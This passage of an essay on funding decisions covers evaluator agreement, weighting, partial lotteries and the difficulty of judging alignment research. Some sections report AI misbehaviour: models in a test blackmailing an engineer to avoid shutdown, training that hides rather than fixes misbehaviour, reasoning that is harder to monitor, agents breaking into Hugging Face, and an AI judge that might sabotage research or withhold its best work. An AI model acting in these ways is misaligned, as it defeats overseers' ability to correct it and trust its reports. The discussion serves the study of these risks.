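The easiest remedy is to collect evaluators' judgments before they talk to each other. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, because each panel had settled on its own view. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that agreement reached through discussion can come from deference to authority or groupthink.

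Discussion can still be worthwhile if it makes individual judgments much more accurate. If it raises the error correlation among 12 evaluators from 0.1 to 0.6, the effective number of independent evaluators falls from 5.7 to 1.6. Their average then improves only if discussion also cuts each person's typical error nearly in half. That could happen when one person knows a decisive fact, for example that someone has already done the experiment. It is less likely when everyone has read the same proposal and is only exchanging impressions.

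A funder can get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by recording evaluators' first judgments, holding the discussion, and asking people to explain any changes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders already produce initial and final versions of their inputs and may publish both. Comparing the two would show how much the meetings brought their judgments closer together, but the funder would still have to decide which version to trust.

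### Different evaluators, different weights

A less accurate evaluator can be more useful than another expert if they make different mistakes from the experts already on the panel. Suppose two experts each have a typical error of 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The average of their scores has a typical error of 8.9 points. If the funder replaces one of them with an outsider whose typical error is 14 points but whose errors are uncorrelated with the remaining expert's, and gives the expert's score twice the weight, the typical error falls to 8.1 points.

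In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3% accurate. The weaker models made different mistakes from the leading ones, but they also made many more, and their votes counted equally.

Evaluators who make different mistakes are harder to find than evaluators who differ in gender or age. In the Norwegian data, mixing reviewers' genders or ages changed disagreement by only 1% or 2%. Differences in training, employer and theoretical commitments might matter more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three tracks, which it kept for 2026, bring in recommenders with different priorities. But Tallinn still chooses the recommenders and may favor people who reason as he does.

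If a funder knows which evaluators tend to make the same mistakes, it can reduce their weights. Suppose X and W have an error correlation of 0.8, Z's errors are unrelated to theirs, and all three are equally accurate. The most accurate weighted average gives X and W each 1/(1 + 0.8) times Z's weight, or about 26% each for X and W and 47% for Z. In the S-process, the funder could similarly lower the curves for X and W so that together they direct little more money than one person would.

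The correlation is hard to measure. Twelve recommenders form 66 pairs, and estimating how similar each pair's errors are would take many projects whose true value is known. Agreement is a poor substitute, because two people who are usually right will agree a lot, and the funder would be penalizing them for it. Even with known answers, the gains can be small. Kohli tried weighting models by accuracy and, separately, using a standard method for estimating each judge's errors. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues used a small set of known answers to select the best voting method for each of eight new datasets, and selected a plain majority vote every time.

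### Letting chance decide

A partial lottery rejects the clearly weak proposals and chooses at random among the rest. Pier and her coauthors recommended this after their NIH study, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses it for one of its programs, and applicants there favor it by about two to one.

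The evidence on agreement and results suggests that reviewers can recognize bad proposals but can't rank good ones. If so, it makes sense to choose among the good ones by lottery. Close decisions already depend heavily on luck. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications in which 59% of the 620 that won funding would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. An open lottery would save reviewers the work of making distinctions they can't make reliably, and applicants would know that losing the draw wasn't a judgment of their work.

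But scores near the cutoff may still contain some information. In Wang's study, average scores beat a lottery even among rejected papers. That lottery included all the rejected papers, while a funder would draw only from proposals that had passed a first review, where scores are probably less informative. A reasonable compromise is to fund the highest-scoring proposals outright and use a lottery only for those whose scores are too close to separate.

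A lottery doesn't correct for bias in the screening that precedes it. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are novel, and reviewers who dislike novelty let only four of them into a pool of 40. A draw for ten grants will then fund one novel proposal on average, compared with two if the screening had been fair. The funder could screen out only proposals with obvious errors, but it would then fund more weak projects.

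Funding a few rejected proposals at random can also reveal a bias that reviewers share, because the funder can later see whether some kinds of rejected work do better than their scores predicted. Something similar happened when US stimulus money let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants that had missed its cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met the cutoff. However, the institute hadn't chosen the 165 at random, and citations would not reveal a bias that the whole field shared.

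## Alignment research whose value is hard to check

Medical funders can usually find out eventually whether a treatment works. Funders of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, may never get such a clear answer. Even Anthropic, which can study its own models more closely than any outside funder can, calls measuring the success of this research "enormously challenging" in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

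### Why good results are hard to recognize

Some alignment research is for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety gives two reasons for funding it: to find techniques for agents near human level, and to find techniques that could scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Researchers can test techniques for near-human-level agents on current models. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, one grantmaker looks for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. Good results on today's models would be weak evidence that such a grant had worked.

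New models can also make a solid result out of date. Reading a model's written reasoning is a common way to catch misbehavior. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A funder who rewarded a monitoring tool for catching problems in last year's models may have paid for something that is already becoming less useful.

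If a precaution works, the visible result may be that nothing happens. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a precaution works, and that if it does, it cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%. A year without an accident raises the funder's confidence that it works only to 51%, and ten such years raise it to 63%. If the precaution would instead cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%, ten years without an accident would raise that confidence only to 51%.

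Asking experts helps less than one might hope, because they often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which suggest that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Most of those reviewers agreed on what a good machine learning paper looks like, whereas alignment researchers also disagree about which approaches could work at all.

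### High scores on the wrong test

A funder could avoid these disputes by paying for test results, but that can go wrong, as one Anthropic study shows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

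The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which cut the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics cut the rate to 3%, and a larger set of those cut it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehavior in automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call the training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without fixing much of it.

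They then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much training data, and the resulting model scored best overall on a broader assessment of misbehavior. If a funder had offered $10,000 for each percentage point reduction in the test rate, it would have owed about $210,000 for either method.

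Anthropic also used the narrow method on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, training it on cases like the test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

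A funder can keep a second test secret and pay only for methods that pass both. This will matter more as AI makes research cheaper. Anthropic has already had Claude train other models, without human help, to score better on public benchmarks for common failures such as deception and flattery. Suppose rewards attract 100 useless methods and two good ones. If each useless method has a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck, about five will pass, so most of the winners will be useless even if both good methods pass. A second, independent test would usually remove all five. But a secret test is still a proxy for a method's value, and teams will learn about it if they can enter many times and see their scores.

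### Whether checking is easier than doing

Evaluators can judge research they couldn't do themselves if checking it is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, treats this as a general principle in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. His example is a large program with subtle bugs. People miss many of them, but if an AI model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it far more easily than they could have found it. A funder could do the same by paying critics, human or AI, to look for flaws in a research project, so that evaluators only have to check the flaws critics report.

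In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the principle. He thinks the intuition comes from a class of problems that computer scientists call NP, such as solving certain equations or guessing a password. NP roughly consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so these examples are weak evidence about other problems. For instance, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

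One reply is that the checker doesn't have to accept every correct answer. Someone who can't tell whether a program will ever stop can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. A funder can likewise refuse any proposal it can't follow. This works only if researchers can put enough of the important work into a form that is easy to check. Otherwise the funder gets checkable work that may not matter much. Critics don't fully solve this problem either, because an argument can persuade everyone and still contain a flaw nobody has found.

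Both sides are right about different kinds of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes work that raises a test score, ordinary science, and conceptual research, where people can do little to check an argument beyond thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about checking empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He expects conceptual research to be harder to check, and notes that people still disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

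Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. Funders similarly rely on a researcher's record and apparent good faith. They have less of this evidence for research by AI systems, so they have to examine the work itself more carefully.

In a direct comparison, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 of AI credits and computing power for experiments. The AI agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One author was confident in the grade and the other was certain. A second test, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had a similar result. Stronger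 models have come out since, so these grades may not hold for current agents.

The grading took days and the original research took months, which fits Leike's principle. But the graders were so confident partly because they had spent those months working on the question themselves. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. A funder who wanted equally confident judgments would need evaluators who had already worked on almost the same problem. In alignment there may be only a few such people, often with a stake in the result.

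The agents had also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never accepted a draft and found many of the problems the authors later raised. The models therefore seem to have been better at criticizing the research than at doing it. But a reviewer that rejects every paper wouldn't have accepted these drafts either, so a funder would also have to test whether the AI reviewers can recognize a good paper.

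### Looking back at past grants

Two people can see the outcome of an older grant and still disagree about whether that outcome was good. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, written from within Coefficient Giving's technical team, praises a colleague's grants for theory and for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, and the piece concludes from this that he achieved far more than he would have by doing research himself.

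Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, took a different view in a comment on Braun (2026), *Dan Braun's Shortform*. He thinks mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models in detail, was probably bad for AI safety overall because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. On this view, many of the recruits that the Coefficient account treats as a benefit were a loss to AI safety. Shlegeris was judging the whole field rather than Coefficient's grants, but his argument would apply to many of those grants.

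Neither is a neutral judge, because Coefficient's staff are assessing their own decisions and Shlegeris runs an organization that competes for the same researchers. Most such reviews aren't neutral either. For example, Hazell (2026), who used to make grants at Coefficient, says in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that Coefficient and similar funders have a strong record of starting organizations and careers that would not otherwise have existed.

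| Work reviewed | Who judged | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regrants, after less than four months | The fund's staff | Whether they would have made the grants themselves | Probably yes for about 80% of the money |
| Manifund regrants, up to three years later | Manifund's staff, with Claude's help | Mostly growth, later funding and use | Six notable successes among 201 projects |
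| Coefficient's theory and interpretability grants | A member of its technical team | Capable researchers funded | More impact than direct research |
| Mechanistic interpretability as a field | Shlegeris | What the researchers could have done instead | Probably harmful |

Only Shlegeris's standard requires an opinion about whether the research was worth doing, and he gave his in a few sentences. Oliver Habryka argues in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that the people who went on to distribute Dustin Moskovitz's money earned his trust partly by evaluating charities in ways outsiders could follow and check. He thinks they have since largely abandoned that as a central project. Habryka runs a rival way of giving away money, but his complaint matters for anyone reviewing a grant later, because outsiders can't tell whether a success came from good judgment or luck if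 the funder never published its reasons.

Later events sometimes provide evidence of a grant's value. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan, and was one of two groups that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A review in June would have missed this use of the money. Redwood's involvement still doesn't show what the investigation was worth, or who would have done it if Redwood hadn't existed.

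Even a careful and independent review can fail to distinguish good funding choices from bad ones if successes are rare. If a funder backs 20 theory projects, each with a 5% chance of a major result, there is a 36% chance that none succeeds. If the funder had chosen badly and each project had only a 1% chance, the chance of no successes would be 82%. A reviewer who starts with even odds on these two possibilities and then sees 20 failures should still think there is a 30% chance that the funder chose well.

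The reviewer also has to decide whether to reward research for its prospects when it began or for its results. Dan Braun, who started the discussion that Shlegeris joined, complained that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research, and wanted to honor people who took risks on ideas that failed. Shlegeris partly agreed, saying he was glad that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had attempted its theoretical work, given its prospects at the time rather than what it achieved. A retroactive funder who pays only for results would give nothing to researchers whose promising ideas failed.

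### Matching the rules to the work

The right rule for combining judgments depends on the kind of work. Measurable engineering includes training methods, monitoring tools and other projects that someone can test on a model. Conceptual theory covers arguments and mathematics about how advanced AI might behave. Training programs (part of "field-building" in AI safety) include courses and fellowships that prepare people for research jobs.

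| Rule | What it needs, when and from whom | Measurable engineering | Conceptual theory | Training programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | Before the grant: recommenders who can value each further dollar | Good, especially for building tests | Good if one recommender knows the subject | Good if recommenders know what participants would otherwise do |
| Regranting | Before the grant: one trusted person with good contacts | Good for small, quick trials | Good if budgets don't depend on quick results | Good for new organizers |
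| Quadratic funding | During the work: many donors who know their own benefit | Good for shared tools | Poor, because few people can judge it | Limited to what participants themselves gained |
| Retroactive funding | Afterward: judges who can measure results | Good with secret tests | Poor, because the wait is too long | Possible with a comparison group |
| Impact certificates | Before: investors who can predict the buyer's verdict | Possible with a committed buyer | Poor | Risky, because investors don't pay for harm |
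| Prediction markets | Before: informed traders. Afterward: a clear result | Good for planned experiments | Mostly limited to predicting a panel | Possible, but staff can influence the result |
| Peer prediction | At any time: evaluators with independent information | Rarely needed if a test exists | Tempting but unproven | Could supplement job data |

Rewards and markets suit engineering because results can arrive within months. A funder could ask traders whether a training method will halve misbehavior on a secret test, run the test, and settle the bets. Researchers who already use a tool can also show how much it helps them through a quadratic funding round. But rewards for passing secret tests don't fund the work of building them. The funder would need ordinary grants for that, chosen by people who understand how a model can pass one test and fail in other situations.

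Theoretical research needs funding before anyone can judge its results. A $200,000 project with a 5% chance of success, a ten-year wait and 10% annual interest would need a retroactive reward of about $10.4 million to break even. Few theorists could wait ten years for payment. Investors could, but they would have to predict the opinions of future judges, who may disagree with each other as much as today's do.

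Mathematical proofs are a partial exception. A computer can check a formal proof, so a funder could safely offer a prize for one. But this check doesn't show whether the proof's definitions describe real AI systems, and evaluators have to settle that with informal argument. Paying theorists for honest opinions of each other's work doesn't help much, because theorists from the same school of thought may share the same errors. For most theory, a funder's best option is probably to rely on one well-informed recommender or regrantor and keep first grants small, so that a mistake wastes little money.

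The leading AI companies are now less likely to pay for this work. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how models work, but now favors research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress with experiments. A philanthropist who rewards only measurable results would therefore add to what the companies already fund. That would matter less if Shlegeris is right to wish that interpretability researchers had taken the practical approach earlier.

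A training program's value is hard to judge, even when its results are easy to count. If a program costs $600,000 and 20 of its graduates take alignment jobs, it seems to have spent $30,000 on each. But if 14 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the program added only six researchers, at $100,000 each. Participants know something about what they would have done otherwise, but they have a reason to speak well of a program whose staff might write them a reference. If Shlegeris is right about interpretability, some of the additional researchers are also working on the wrong thing.

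A lottery among borderline applicants would give a better estimate. For example, if a program admitted 30 of 60 such applicants at random, it might find three years later that 15 of those 30 work in alignment, compared with 11 of the other 30. That difference could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, the program would need about 110 people in each group before the result was reasonably convincing. Several programs could pool their data to reach that number sooner.

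Certificates are a poor choice for training programs because some graduates may go on to make AI more capable and more dangerous, and investors would lose nothing if they did. All of these rules also depend on someone proposing the program. Hazell points out that grantmakers recruit founders and create new projects as well as judging applications. Pooling more opinions about existing applications would not replace that work.

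### Waiting for better judges

A funder who trusts none of today's judges could keep the money until better ones exist, possibly including AI systems. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discusses why donors might spend money on AI labor during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If AI can soon do a year of research for the price of a week's, money saved until then will buy much more. The paper also discusses why donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving.

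Whether it is better to wait depends on how quickly research loses its value. Suppose today's judges pick useful projects 20% of the time, judges in two years will do so 40% of the time, and savings grow by 10% a year. Each dollar would buy 2.4 times as much useful research after the wait. Waiting is better unless research done two years later is worth less than about 41% as much as research done now. Its value could easily fall below that if developers have already trained and released the systems it was meant to make safe.

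The shortage of grantmakers may delay funding anyway. 80,000 Hours expects that much of the new money for AI safety could take years to spend, and Hazell estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. A funder who waits for better judges would add to this delay, unless AI also helps clear the backlog.

AI judges could be useful sooner for some kinds of work than for others. A commenter on Austin Chen's list of open questions said that AI is already superhuman at forecasting. But forecasts can be checked against later events, and there may never be an event that settles a judgment about theory. Carlsmith suggests first using AI to do a great deal of empirical alignment research, which people can check, including research on better ways to evaluate AI's conceptual work. On this view, a funder who wants better judges later has to pay for some of that research now.

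An AI judge could also deceive the funder. Carlsmith warns that an AI system secretly seeking power might sabotage research or hold back its best work. Such a system would have reason to give low scores to the research most likely to expose it. Even an honest model might overrate work that resembles its training data, and several models could share that error. The funder could test AI judges on old projects whose results it knows, but this would reveal little about how well they judge new theory.

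A funder can make grants now and keep the proposals, evaluators' forecasts, data and rejected applications for later judges to examine, rather than waiting or relying only on today's judges. The later judges could then adjust regrantors' budgets or award further prizes. If they are no better than today's judges, the funder has lost only the cost of keeping records.

### Rewards that arrive after the crisis

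Prizes awarded by future judges are a form of retroactive funding, which is supposed to work through the promise of a reward. People who believe the promise will do the work before a crisis, and if the work prevents a catastrophe, there will still be a funder to pay for it. The objection that a reward paid after a crisis can't pay for work that would have prevented it is therefore partly a misunderstanding.

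The objection is stronger when researchers and investors doubt that the promised reward will be paid or will still be worth much. In the years around a crisis, governments might seize AI companies, the funder might change its priorities, as Optimism did, or money might matter much less. Because of these risks, investors would offer less for a share of the reward, and useful work could go unfunded even if the promised sum looked generous.

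A funder also can't learn much from a reward that comes so late, because by the time it finds out that its first choices were bad, it can't choose again. And if nothing went wrong, hundreds of teams could each claim that their work was the reason. The funder could learn sooner by paying some of the money as a grant at the start, some after a secret test a year later, and the rest after five years. Before the last payment, someone would still have to decide who deserved the credit.

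The prize money may not last until then. If a funder keeps it in AI shares and they lose 80% of their value, the funder might not be able to pay what it promised. Chen wrote his questions for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and published them the next month with comments from about five people. One commenter suggested that a crash in AI companies' value might not hurt the field much, because funding would be worth less if AI had slowed down. That may be true of new grants, but researchers who relied on the promise of a prize would already have done the work.
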